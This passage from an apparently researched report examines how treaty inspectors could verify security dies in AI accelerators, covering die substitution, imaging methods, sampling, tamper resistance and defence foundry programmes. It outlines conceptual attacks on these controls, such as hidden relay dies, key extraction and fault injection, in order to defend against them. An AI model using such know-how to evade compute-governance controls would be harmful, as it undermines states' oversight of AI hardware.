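Encrypting the accelerator's data would be much harder. The chips in the 2023 study had about 309,000 cells per square millimetre at 65 nm and 1.5 million at 28 nm. Suppose an encryption engine takes 100,000 cells, handles one 16-byte block per clock cycle, and runs at 500 megahertz at 65 nm and 1 gigahertz at 28 nm. To handle the MI455X's peak traffic, the engines alone would need roughly the following area. The imaging times cover only the lowest layer of one sample.

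| Traffic | Area at 65 nm | Imaging time | Area at 28 nm | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network cards | 24 mm² | 13 days | 2.5 mm² | 4 days |
| Other accelerators | 150 mm² | 11 weeks | 15 mm² | 3 weeks |
| Memory | 940 mm² | 16 months | 95 mm² | 5 months |

The 65 nm die for memory traffic would be larger than a lithography machine can normally print. It would also take longer to inspect than a 28 nm die doing the same job. Each square millimetre takes about a third as long to photograph, but the die needs about ten times the area.

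Recomputing samples of the accelerator's work gives a similar result. If a unit that multiplies and adds 16-bit numbers takes 1,500 cells, performing the 13 trillion operations per second that Petrie and Aarne want would take about 63 square millimetres of silicon at 65 nm, but only 6 at 28 nm.

The links may also be an obstacle, since older circuits send and receive more slowly and would need more wires to carry the same traffic. A die could avoid much of this problem by sampling the traffic or counting transfers, as long as the verifier could trust whatever supplied the data.

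A 28 nm process therefore looks like the best compromise for a die that handles network traffic or recomputes samples, provided its designers exclude the look-alike cells. A die that only checks identities and licences could use 65 nm. At that node, the microscope study found every change, and no two cells with different functions had identical via patterns. Full encryption of memory traffic would need either a very large 28 nm die or a finer process that public methods can't yet inspect.

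## How could inspectors confirm that the audited die is inside the finished package?

Auditing a die under an electron microscope destroys it, so the dies that go into accelerators have never been fully examined. An assembler, which one side may distrust, then seals them under a lid, and the treaty relies on what is in those packages.

*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang 2023) points out that this gap between checking a chip and using it affects nearly every inspection method. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware designer in Singapore, once investigated a faulty batch of memory cards by dissolving their plastic cases with acid. He found very different chips inside cards labeled with the same brand and capacity.

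### One die's route into a package

A security die might measure 2 mm by 2 mm and sit beside the compute die on an interposer. Someone could substitute another die after the audit but before the package is finished.

| Stage | What happens | How someone could make the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer | The foundry tests the dies and inspectors take samples | Swap the wafer after the sampling |
| Dicing | A saw separates the dies | Mix in dies from another wafer |
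| Storage and transport | Trays or reels hold thousands of loose dies | Exchange a tray or reel |
| Bonding | A machine places the die face down on the interposer | Load the machine with substitutes for some packages |
| Lid and final test | The factory seals the package and tests it | Rebuild packages that supposedly failed |
| Shipment | Packages travel to a server manufacturer | Replace them with lookalikes |

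Substituting dies early is the most efficient approach for an attacker, because one swapped wafer could supply 15,000 packages. After bonding, the attacker would have to tamper with expensive packages one at a time. The early stages are also the easiest to guard, because the roughly 330 wafers needed for five million dies would fit in 14 standard carriers.

Vashistha and colleagues consider three cases: a dishonest interposer foundry, a dishonest foundry and assembler together, and a dishonest distributor or customer. They find the attacks hardest to detect in the second case, because the assembler can work out the design of the whole package. In all three cases, they assume that the company designing the package is honest, but rival states could not make that assumption.

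### Custody and observed assembly

Inspectors from both states could seal the carriers, count the dies at each handover and put cameras wherever people handle them. They would need to look for missing dies as well as extra ones, because a stolen die could give an attacker a working key. If a factory claimed to have broken 1% of five million dies, 50,000 would be unaccounted for unless inspectors collected the pieces. Inspectors would also need to collect rejected packages, because a factory making five million packages at a 98% yield would scrap about 100,000, and many of those might contain working compute dies.

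Watching the assembly would be harder to negotiate, because packaging companies keep their processes secret. One compromise would be to attach the security die last, in a separate room that both states guard, so that inspectors see one machine instead of the whole factory. But this would require heating the package again, which might damage some of the earlier connections.

Tehranipoor has proposed supervising assembly remotely. As Edwards describes the scheme, a security module at the factory authenticates each chiplet and connects to a server elsewhere, which controls the tests. The factory can't secretly make extra packages or relabel old parts. Each chiplet also records how long it has operated, and a shared ledger exposes anyone who resets that record. Rival states could run the server jointly, but the server would still check only keys and test results, not circuits.

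### Why the right key is not enough

A die that answers a challenge correctly has access to the right secret. An attacker might extract that secret from a genuine die and store it in a substitute, then destroy the original so that the same identity never appears twice. A PUF would make extraction harder, but an attacker who learned the PUF's output could store it in the substitute as an ordinary number.

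It might be easier to leave the audited die in the package and isolate it. A dishonest assembler could connect it to the rest of the package only through a second, hidden die. The hidden die would forward challenges to the audited die and return its signatures, but would replace the compute die's reports with false ones before the audited die signed them. Every cryptographic check would pass, even with a perfect PUF, because the audited die would be in the package.

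Built-in self-tests have a similar weakness. Huang warns that a Trojan can include extra circuitry that supplies the correct answers during a test.

Keys are still worth checking because the test is cheap and inspectors can repeat it on every accelerator for years. The keys would be more useful if the states signed each die's certificate only after inspecting the die in place on the interposer, because a die stolen from storage would then have no valid certificate.

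### Physical fingerprints

To connect a key to a particular piece of silicon, inspectors could record a physical fingerprint, a pattern of random flaws that is very hard to copy. Some of Huang's infrared images show diagonal marks from texture that wafer processing left on the back of a chip. He describes them as artifacts, but marks like these might identify a die. The procedure could work like this:

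1. After dicing, inspectors photograph the back of each die and record the image with the die's public key.
2. After bonding, they photograph the die again and compare the images.
3. They challenge the die to prove that it holds the recorded key.
4. Both states sign the certificate, and the factory attaches the lid while inspectors watch.

A substitute die would be very unlikely to match the audited die by chance. Suppose software reduces each image to 256 bits, and two images of the same die differ in about 5% of those bits, while images of different dies differ in about half. If inspectors accept up to 51 differing bits, a genuine die will almost never fail, and the chance that a random substitute passes is less than 1 in 10²².

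Wear and processing are more serious problems. Factories often grind the backs of dies after bonding to make them level, which would remove the marks. Inspectors would have to watch the grinding and take a new fingerprint afterwards, or use features deeper in the silicon. A matching fingerprint would also show only that the die is the one they photographed earlier, so they would still rely on the destructive audit for evidence about its circuits.

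### Infrared light through the back of the die

Inspectors could look through the die's exposed back before the lid goes on, because silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres. Ordinary camera sensors can detect some of that light. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera and lit the backs of chips with 1,070-nanometre LEDs. The light passed through the silicon, reflected off the metal closest to the transistors and returned to the camera. The method does no damage and works on chips already soldered to a circuit board.

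In *Automated Stitching of Chip Images* (2024), Huang describes his machine, which photographs a chip in patches 0.8 mm wide with a 10× lens and uses software to join the images. Each image takes a few seconds, and a 2 mm die would need at least nine. If each die took one minute, about ten machines could photograph five million dies in a year, so inspectors could realistically check every one.

Infrared images would not show every gate. Each pixel in Huang's sharpest image covers about 1.1 micrometres, close to the limit for this light, while a typical logic gate on a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall. He could identify memory blocks and other large structures, and on a 55 nm chip he could make out individual transistors in some of the larger circuits. Infrared inspection would therefore reveal a die with a different arrangement of blocks, but would probably miss a Trojan that replaced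 two cells.

Huang suggests combining the images with a self-test that mixes data from the chip's normal operation into its answer. A Trojan would need extra memory to fake this answer, and the more data the test includes, the more space the Trojan takes up. He estimates that at 28 nm, a few bits of data would make the Trojan take up several square micrometres, enough to change how that part of the chip scatters infrared light. The estimate is rough, and the extra circuits might be harder to notice if the attacker spread them out.

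Sharper lenses exist, but *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) notes that they have a much smaller field of view. It proposes using several wavelengths to recognise standard cells without seeing every detail, and supports the idea with theory rather than photographs of real chips.

Each state could build its own equipment instead of trusting its rival's. *Open-IRIS*, Aaron Becker's MIT undergraduate thesis, describes a low-cost, fully open-source version. The die would probably be thicker than the samples in these experiments. Huang calculates that 0.3 mm of silicon transmits about 10% of light at 1,000 nanometres. At 0.7 mm, that falls to about 0.5% in each direction, so inspectors would need longer exposures or a slightly longer wavelength.

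The lid is the greatest limitation, because infrared light can't pass through metal. Inspectors would have to take their pictures after the dies are bonded and before the package is sealed. If the security die were underneath a hybrid-bonded compute die, the compute die's wiring would block the view from above.

### X-rays of the whole package

X-rays can pass through a package's lid, and tomography combines X-ray images taken from many angles into a 3D model. In *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2026) scanned an Nvidia P100, an older accelerator that uses TSMC's CoWoS packaging. At a resolution of 0.7 micrometres, they could see the solder bumps and the vertical connections that run through the interposer, but not the fine wiring just below the microbumps.

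Inspection on a production line would be coarser, because the X-ray source can't be very close to the part of interest when a large package has to rotate in front of it. For a simulated production-line system, Yahyaei and colleagues calculated a resolution of about 7 micrometres and recommend that features be two to three times larger than the resolution. Such a system might show microbumps but not hybrid bonds with a 6-micrometre pitch.

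Silicon is nearly transparent to most X-rays, so a scan would reveal little about the transistors, and a substitute die with the same size and bumps would pass. But tomography could expose the hidden die in the isolation attack, because that die would need its own metal connections. It could also show whether someone had removed or added bumps.

Yahyaei and colleagues suggest designing packages to be easier to inspect. For a scan resolution of 0.5 micrometres, for example, they recommend a pitch of at least 1.5 micrometres for wires in the interposer. A security die that used only UCIe's small management link could easily follow this rule. Its designers could also leave empty space around its wires so that any extra connection would stand out. Scanning every package seems feasible, since carmakers already require every unit of some parts to be physically inspected, at volumes of about a million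 a year.

Laboratory equipment can't yet resolve all the features that are smaller than bumps but larger than transistors. According to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, commercial machines typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, and the industry has no good option for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres. The experimental machine it describes resolves 75 to 80 nanometres, but only after technicians thin the circuit layers to 3.3 micrometres and the silicon behind them to 8.6 micrometres.

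### Ptychographic X-ray laminography

Ptychography produces the sharpest X-ray images. A narrow X-ray beam moves across the chip in overlapping spots, and a detector records how each spot scatters the beam. Software then works out which structure would produce all the recorded patterns. Earlier versions required researchers to cut a tiny pillar out of the chip. Laminography avoids this by tilting and rotating the chip, so the beam always takes a fairly short path through the silicon.

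Levi and Aeppli report in *The Naked Chip* (2022) that their team scanned a square 0.3 mm wide in 30 hours at a resolution of 500 nanometres, and an area 40 micrometres wide in 60 hours at 19 nanometres. At the same speeds, scanning a 4-square-millimetre security die would take about eight weeks at the coarser resolution and 22 years at the finer one.

The images are detailed enough to follow a chip's wiring, which photographs of its lowest layer can't show. In *Chip Scan*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020) added a fake wiring pattern to a copy of a chip's design file, and software detected the mismatch between the altered file and the real chip. They imagine a certification service that uses this method to confirm that factories have followed their customers' designs.

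This kind of scan would not work on a finished accelerator, because the X-rays penetrate only about 30 micrometres. The supplement to *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom* (2019) reports that the team first polished the chip's silicon down to 20 micrometres, although the Paul Scherrer Institut's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* says the method needs no complex sample preparation. The scan leaves the wiring intact, but inspectors would still have to take the package apart.

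They would also need a synchrotron. Huang notes that someone could swap the sample on the way unless inspectors carried it there and back themselves. Processing the scan data can take longer than scanning. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) reports that the reference image for its faster method, which covered a piece of chip about 25 by 93 micrometres, took 12.5 hours to scan and 362 hours to process on eight Nvidia V100 accelerators.

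Brighter X-ray sources could make scanning much faster. Holler and colleagues predicted that a 10,000-fold increase in brightness would let them scan a square millimetre at 50 nanometres in under 30 hours. At that rate, a security die would take about five days, and the images would probably show most of the wiring on a 65 nm die. Brighter sources could also, in theory, cut the data collection for an image with 4-nanometre resolution from 40 hours to one, according to Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*. But in 2025 the team that made that image still considered the method too slow for large-scale inspection (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*).

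### Sound waves and destructive opening

Acoustic microscopes send ultrasound into a package and record the echoes. Gaps reflect sound strongly, so these microscopes are good at finding cracks and separated layers, which might indicate that someone removed and reattached a die. A scan usually takes minutes and does no damage. But Vashistha and colleagues say a scan can't detect the smallest microbumps, and it would show nothing about the logic.

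Opening the package gives the best view of the circuits. The security die faces down, so inspectors could remove the lid and grind away the silicon from the back, as in the 2023 microscope study, without detaching the die. Tehranipoor estimates that comparing a chiplet with its layout takes about 30 hours and hopes to reduce this to 10. He suggests that independent "provers" do the work so that chiplet companies don't have to give their layouts to every customer.

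Stacked dies are much harder to examine. *Failure Analysis in Transition* (Kottur, Takia and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 100 people who work on chips, packaging and fault analysis. Of the new technologies, 54% chose hybrid bonding as the hardest to analyse. Respondents also rated sharper non-destructive imaging as the most helpful improvement. Many of these specialists can get design files and help from the manufacturer, so treaty inspectors, who may have neither, could easily find the analysis harder.

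| Method | Finished package with lid | Die beside the compute die, before the lid | Die hybrid-bonded to the compute die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared | No | Shows large blocks | Only if the die's back is exposed |
| X-ray tomography | Shows bumps | Shows bumps more clearly | Misses individual bonds on a production line |
| Laminography | No | Only after removal and thinning | Only after removal and thinning |
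| Acoustic | Mainly gaps under the lid | Gaps and cracks | Gaps between the dies |
| Opening and electron microscopy | Shows cells but destroys the package | Shows cells but destroys the assembly | Possible, but very difficult |

No method in the table can examine individual gates in a package that will later go into use. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states will often have to combine imperfect tools that make up for one another's weaknesses. Companies already combine tests to find counterfeit parts. According to the University of Florida's *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (2018), the AS6171 standard adds tests as the risk rises, including X-rays, acoustic microscopy and opening the package.

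For a side-by-side security die, the most promising combination is to photograph every die in infrared before the lid goes on and then open a random sample of finished packages. To pass the photographic check, an attacker would have to make a substitute that closely resembles the real die, which would probably require another set of masks. Inspectors could then use the opened packages to check whether the die's cells match the audited design.

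### How many packages should inspectors open?

If 1% of finished packages contain a substitute die, opening 300 packages at random would find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only 0.1% do, the probability falls to about 26%.

The last row of this table is for a case in which 2,048 of five million packages are substitutes. DeepSeek used that many accelerators to train V3. The costs are based on an assumed $30,000 per accelerator.

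| Share of packages with a substitute | Chance of finding one in 300 | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Cost of the larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 | $90 million |
| 0.04% | 12% | About 7,300 | $220 million |

Even $220 million is only about 0.15% of what five million accelerators would cost. Microscope time could be a bigger obstacle than cost. If each 28 nm die takes 150 hours, ten microscopes would need six months to photograph 300 dies and more than 12 years to photograph 7,300. Inspectors could save time by photographing a few dies completely and only a small part of the rest, but they would then be more likely to miss a small change.

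Even a 26% risk of exposure might deter a covert violator, but a clean result would not rule out serious cheating. If inspectors found no substitutes in 300 packages, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of all packages contained them, which could still mean almost 50,000 accelerators.

These figures assume a random sample. Opening packages that had failed their final test would be much cheaper, but a dishonest assembler could keep substitutes out of that group. The assembler should first give inspectors a complete list of serial numbers. The two states could then combine secret random numbers to choose the sample, as in the proposal for monitoring a data centre's boundary, and inspectors would collect the chosen packages immediately. If the assembler claimed to have lost one, inspectors would have to treat it as a possible substitute. They would also need to keep sampling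 throughout production, because an assembler could behave honestly at first and start cheating later.

Inspectors must also reliably recognise a substitute when they open one. If they recognised only half, a sample of 300 would have a 78% chance of exposing a 1% substitution rate, and they would need about 600 to get back to 95%. A larger sample helps only if they have some chance of recognising each substitute. If every substitute had the same change to its transistors' chemistry and the microscope couldn't detect it, inspectors would find no substitutes even if they opened all five million packages.

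An accused assembler could also dispute a positive result by blaming the inspectors for any damage. Kottur and colleagues warn that opening a package can move cracks, smear the boundaries between layers or remove evidence. Both sides should therefore X-ray the package together before opening it and keep some unopened packages from the same batch. Inspectors would have to take part of their sample from working data centres, because someone could replace packages after they leave the factory.

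## How well would the die resist removal, replacement and disconnection?

Once a package has passed inspection and shipped, its owner can keep it for years and practise tampering on thousands of others like it. The owner might remove the security die, replace it with an imitation, or leave it in place and cut its connections. How well the die resists these attacks depends partly on how hard it is to reach without ruining the accelerator, but even more on whether the accelerator can run without the die.

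### Pairing the dies

Petrie and colleagues suggested pairing each accelerator cryptographically with one particular secure processor. In a package with a security die, the compute die would start up locked and send a challenge that only its paired security die could answer. The accelerator would stay locked if the owner removed or disconnected the security die, or replaced it with one from another package, which would have the wrong key.

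Pairing puts the lock in the compute die, so an owner who can disable the lock, or make it accept a wrong answer, doesn't have to touch the security die. A paired security die may therefore be no harder to bypass than an on-die block, and it relies on a lock that rival states can't fully inspect. If the security die instead controlled the compute die's power or memory traffic, it would avoid this weakness, because the owner would have to rebuild that connection to bypass it.

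Every pair also needs its own secret. Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting the accelerator's firmware with a key that tampering would destroy. But if all the accelerators use the same firmware, one decrypted copy could unlock them all, and one rogue employee could leak it.

### Attacks after the package is built

This table compares the main attacks by where the verification hardware sits. The entries are rough judgements based on how the parts are joined, not test results.

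| Attack | Discrete module | Microbumped die | Hybrid-bonded die | On-die block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal or replacement | Board-repair tools, little damage | Packaging equipment, some accelerators lost | Specialised equipment, most accelerators lost | Destroys the compute die |
| Cutting or rerouting connections | Wires exposed on the board | Wires inside the package, near fragile parts | Contacts sealed between two dies | Requires editing the compute die |
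| Fault injection | Owner controls the module's power and surroundings | Lid limits access | Lid and compute die limit access | Lid limits access |
| Key extraction | No risk to the accelerator | Requires opening the package | Requires opening the package and reaching a sealed die | Requires reaching very fine circuits |
| Diversion before assembly | Easy if the accelerator works alone | Possible unless the compute die starts locked | Possible unless the compute die starts locked | Not possible |

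The Chinese trade in HBM desoldered from GPU packages shows that people can detach microbumped parts and expect them to work. But the buyers wanted the memory and didn't need the rest of the package to keep working. An owner removing a security die could discard the die but would need the accelerator to keep working, and the trade doesn't show how many accelerators would survive.

The closest evidence on removing a hybrid-bonded die is the failure-analysis survey in which specialists rated hybrid bonding the hardest new technology to examine. This suggests that removal would also be difficult, but the survey includes no survival rate.

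An active interposer would be even harder to remove. In the design Williams and colleagues favour, the other dies sit on it and communicate through it, so removing it would require rebuilding the package.

Cutting a connection is usually easier than removing a die. A security die in the corner of the package might connect only through UCIe's four-bump management link. A hybrid-bonded die could have 100,000 contacts spread over its face, and the designers could route essential signals through many of them.

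Fault injection, which disturbs a chip's voltage, clock or circuits to cause an error the attacker can exploit, could appeal to a covert violator because some forms may leave no visible damage. According to *Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology*, a 2020 survey, stacking should make such attacks harder because the dies enclose one another. Vashistha and colleagues describe a sensor that has detected several kinds of fault injection by measuring small changes in circuit delays. The chip can also repeat important checks and compare the results.

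In an accelerator, though, the sensor would have to distinguish an attack from the large changes in current that normal workloads cause. If it is too sensitive, ordinary training could set it off.

An attacker who extracted the security die's key could make an imitation answer in its place. Petrie and Aarne point out that even a PUF's secret passes through wires and registers when the chip uses it. They suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those circuits without destroying the PUF. Giving each pair of security die and accelerator its own key would also limit the damage, since each extracted key would unlock only one accelerator.

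### Diverting compute dies before assembly

Someone could also take compute dies from the foundry and package them without security dies. Building the security block into the compute die rules this out. A separate security die, however firmly bonded, prevents it only if the compute die cannot run alone.

Suppose five million accelerators each need two compute dies. If the foundry falsely reported 1% of the ten million dies as defective, it could supply dies for 50,000 unrestricted accelerators. Whoever assembled them would still need HBM and advanced packaging, which few companies can provide.

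Guarding the compute dies would be a much larger job than guarding the security dies. A standard wafer holds about 65 compute dies of this size, so ten million would take more than 150,000 wafers even if every die worked. The security dies would take about 330 wafers.

The compute dies should therefore leave the foundry locked. Each could contain both states' public keys and run only after receiving a pairing certificate signed by both states. Inspectors would issue the certificate only after the security die was in place. A stolen compute die would then be useless unless the thief could defeat its lock. The states would still have to check that the foundry had no second set of masks for making compute dies without the lock.

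### Secrets that depend on intact wiring

A pairing key shows that the right secret is present, but it doesn't show that the wiring is original. The dies could check the wiring by measuring how long signals take to cross it. These delays differ slightly from package to package, so they can serve as a physically unclonable function (PUF).

Deric and Holcomb, in *Know Time to Die*, tested this on dozens of programmable chips, each containing several dies on an interposer. The receiving die adjusted its clock in small steps to find when signals arrived from its neighbour. With 144 measuring circuits, the total difference between two readings of the same chip averaged 68 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and never exceeded 124. Between different chips, it averaged 848 and was never below 686. A threshold set well between 124 and 686 picoseconds could therefore accept the original die and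 reject a replacement.

To pass off a substitute die, an attacker would need to match the original's delays to within picoseconds without access to the receiver's measurements. Deric and Holcomb also estimate that a sophisticated probe touching one of these wires would slow the wire's signal by about 4%, which should be detectable, but they did not test this. MITRE's *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026) describes a US patent, granted in June, on using such delays to check chiplets.

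In an accelerator, the compute die would have to take the measurements, because it must refuse to run if the security die is missing. Deric and Holcomb assume that the receiving die is trustworthy. This assumption is reasonable if the threat is an owner tampering with a finished package, but not if the threat is the compute die's designer.

*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) proposes putting the delay circuits in the interposer. In simulations, the circuits added less than 0.23% to its area and produced the same output about 98% of the time. They could also detect a route whose delay had changed since manufacture. However, the design needs an interposer with reprogrammable wiring, which is still mainly a research technology, and a trusted party must record the original measurements.

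Another method needs no signal wires between the dies. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) used one die to draw current at chosen frequencies and measure how the shared power supply responded. Even an inactive circuit affects this response. The sensors distinguished a design with 129 wires between two dies from one with 133, and detected a Trojan in a neighbouring die. The same approach might detect physical damage, since the *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) cites research finding that almost any probing or polishing of a chiplet changes the electrical response, and that even a scratch can.

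Monfared and colleagues imitated tampering by reprogramming a chip, without altering the package. Their method also needs reference measurements from an untouched device. An accelerator's power supply would be much noisier, so the security die might have to take its readings while the compute die was held in reset.

These checks would be especially useful against a covert violator because the dies could test every package at each start-up, while inspectors can open only a small sample.

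### Locks throughout the compute die

The compute die could contain thousands of locks instead of one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Petrie in which each lock has fewer than 40,000 transistors, checks licences independently and controls some essential circuits nearby. Ten thousand of these locks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

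An owner might have to edit the compute die in thousands of places. If each edit took ten minutes, 10,000 edits would take 69 days per chip. If each edit succeeded 99.9% of the time and any failure ruined the chip, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive. The owner's odds would be much better if a failed edit disabled only the circuits around it, since most of the chip would still work.

These locks have no shared protective boundary, so an attacker can try to reach any of them. If all 10,000 accept the same signature, a stolen signing key opens them all without any physical work, and a shared design flaw could do the same. A single enclosed security processor is easier to protect, but defeating it alone could unlock the whole accelerator.

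Combining a security die with distributed locks looks stronger than using either alone. The die could control when the accelerator can run, and the locks could make that control hard to bypass. But this would require extensive changes to the compute die, which a separate security die was partly meant to avoid.

### Meshes, sensors and enclosures

A protective mesh is a pattern of fine wires that covers sensitive circuits. Cutting or moving a wire changes its resistance or capacitance. Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu (2019), in *3D Integration*, propose an "all around" version for two stacked dies, an untested concept with a mesh over each outer face and vertical wires around the edges. The design works best with the dies back to back, but a security die that needs close access to the compute die's signals would usually be bonded face to face or face to back.

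Heat limits where a mesh can go. Petrie and colleagues calculate that an 820-square-millimetre die giving off 700 watts through 2 centimetres of copper would be about 42°C hotter than the outside of the copper. With 2 millimetres of copper, the difference would be only about 4°C. But by the same formula, a layer of ordinary plastic a tenth of a millimetre thick would add almost 300°C. A mesh on plastic film therefore couldn't sit between the compute die and its cooler, although it might cover the security die, which produces little heat.

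A larger enclosure could also surround the cooler, with pipes passing through the enclosure wall. Petrie and Aarne describe several kinds of sensors for such enclosures, including detectors for radiation, lasers and sudden temperature changes. Several independent sensors would be harder to defeat than one.

If the sensors detect tampering, they could trigger antifuses, tiny gaps in the circuit that a high voltage permanently closes. Designers could scatter thousands or millions of these through the compute die, including in the circuits that do multiplication. A simpler option, which would not require a new compute die, is to store enough charge to burn out critical circuits.

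The sensors need a battery to work while the accelerator is unplugged. In Petrie and colleagues' design, losing battery power also triggers the response, so an accelerator left too long in storage could destroy itself. The heat from soldering a package to its board might also set off the temperature sensors, unless the factory activated them afterwards. A mesh that works as a PUF needs no battery, but producing its key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

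False alarms could be very expensive if each one destroyed an accelerator. If a million accelerators checked their sensors every hour and one check in a million wrongly reported tampering, there would be 8,760 false alarms a year. At $30,000 per accelerator, the losses would be $263 million a year. At one error per billion checks, they would fall to about $260,000. A safer design would pause the accelerator after one unusual reading and destroy it only if several sensors detected tampering. It would also have to prevent an enemy from triggering the response across a whole data centre.

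Protecting each package separately makes repairs easier, but the manufacturer would have more trouble finding out why a package failed. If opening the package destroyed the circuits, it would also destroy some evidence of ordinary faults.

The best existing enclosures protect much smaller and cooler devices. Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest US government rating for cryptographic hardware. They knew of no public break of any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. They think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still lists tamper-proofing for chips and servers as an open research problem.

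### What would each altered package cost?

The cost of an attack includes the accelerators it destroys. If each attempt costs *c* in labour and equipment, a fraction *y* of the accelerators survive, and each is worth *V*, then

extra cost per unrestricted accelerator = [*c* + (1 − *y*) × *V*] / *y*

The table assumes that an accelerator costs $30,000. The other inputs are guesses, chosen to show how the placements might compare. The first three rows cover hardware that the owner can defeat by removing or disconnecting it, and the last covers a lock in the compute die.

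| Placement | Cost per attempt | Accelerators that survive | Extra cost per success | Share of accelerator's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete module | $200 | 99% | $500 | 2% |
| Microbumped die | $2,000 | 80% | $10,000 | 33% |
| Hybrid-bonded die | $10,000 | 20% | $170,000 | 570% |
| On-die block | $10,000 | 50% | $50,000 | 170% |

An owner would choose the cheapest method that works. Pairing a microbumped die with the compute die would raise the owner's cost from $10,000 to $50,000, because the owner would have to defeat the compute die's lock. But a hybrid bond would not raise that cost to $170,000 if the owner could defeat the same lock for $50,000.

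Pairing would protect even a discrete module from simple removal, so the module's position might matter little for an agreement that requires only a licence. Position matters more if the hardware has to measure the accelerator's work, because an owner could leave a discrete module connected but feed it false data through the exposed wires. The compute die could encrypt its own reports to protect them, but this would not protect readings from a power sensor on the board.

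The extra cost depends heavily on the survival rate, which would probably improve with practice. If 95% of accelerators survived the removal of a microbumped die, the extra cost would fall from $10,000 to about $3,700. For an attack on the compute die's lock, a 90% survival rate would reduce it from $50,000 to about $14,000.

An owner who cheats covertly has to hide both the altered packages and the ones destroyed in the attempt. If 80% of packages survived the attack, an owner who wanted 2,048 unrestricted accelerators, enough for DeepSeek's V3 run, would need to attack 2,560 and would destroy 512 of them. Those losses might not look suspicious in a large fleet. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run, 100,000 accelerators would have almost 20,000 interruptions per year. Many would not involve a dead accelerator, but the owner could still blame ordinary faults for a few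 hundred dead ones. Inspectors should therefore collect every failed package and investigate any accelerator that stops reporting.

The altered packages would also have to pass electrical checks and random inspections. Developing a method that leaves no trace might cost a lot, and a covert violator could spread that cost over only a few accelerators. A $100 million programme would add about $49,000 to each of 2,048 accelerators, but only $1,000 to each of 100,000. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections, is a more suitable standard than perfect tamper-proofing, and that seems right for covert violators.

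An overt violator that wanted to free 100,000 accelerators from their security dies would spend $5 billion if each one freed cost an extra $50,000. If only half survived the process, it would have to put 200,000 through, which would take 200 days with 1,000 machines that each processed one package per day. Other states would have time to respond, and the violator might be unable to replace the accelerators it had destroyed.

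A violator with a stolen signing key, or a flaw it could exploit through firmware, would avoid most of that cost and delay. It could unlock the fleet in days without opening a package, wherever the security die sat. Physical protection would therefore deter an overt violator only if no shared secret or flaw could unlock every chip.

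## What do defence microelectronics programmes show?

The closest practical experience with these problems comes from the US Defense Department. It needs trustworthy chips for weapons and communications, but commercial companies make most of them, often overseas. Over the past two decades, US agencies have vetted factories, split designs between plants, put tiny identity chips into packages and paid for packages that combine dies from several suppliers. A security die could draw on all of this work, although only one government had to trust the results of each programme.

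### Trusting people

*A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) traces the Trusted Foundry programme to 2003, when the Deputy Secretary of Defense called for a strategy to secure trusted chips. The programme began in 2004, and IBM became the only foundry under a ten-year contract. GAO, Congress's auditor, testified in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015) that officials decided whom to trust by assessing the people and processes behind each chip. Suppliers needed security clearances for their buildings and staff. The programme had accredited 64 suppliers by August 2014, but only IBM offered the leading-edge processes the military needed.

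IBM then left the business, transferring its factories in 2015 to GlobalFoundries, whose main investor was the government of the United Arab Emirates. The Potomac Institute reports that a new US subsidiary had to sign a special security agreement before it could take over the contract. In 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes below 12 nanometres, and the military lost its trusted source of the newest chips.

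The government could do little to prevent this because its orders were so small. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Microelectronics Technology Development and Support* (2017) puts the programme's budget at $49.2 million in 2016 and $52.9 million in 2017, while GAO says a leading-edge factory can cost several billion dollars a year.

The programme still exists, and Chesebrough (2023) counted 83 accredited suppliers, including 16 foundries. In 2023, GlobalFoundries won a ten-year contract for chips at 12 nanometres and larger, which I-Connect007 reports is worth $3.1 billion (*U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*). For newer chips, the Defense Department awarded Intel $3 billion in 2024 for a project called Secure Enclave. Blessing warns that the department is unprepared for what happens if Intel drops the manufacturing process involved.

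A security die would avoid the worst of this, since it could use an older process. But its makers would have even less commercial influence than the US military. Five million dies would need about 330 wafers, less than a day's output for a large factory, so the parties might have to pay a foundry to keep an old process running.

### Trusting measurements

The Defense Department has been moving towards a method it first called quantifiable assurance. Foundries already record detailed data about every batch of wafers to find manufacturing faults, and the new method checks such data for signs of interference. An unexplained delay might mean someone had time to tamper with a batch. Unusual machine settings could show that the foundry had treated one customer's wafers differently, and mismatched counts could reveal that extra chips were made in secret.

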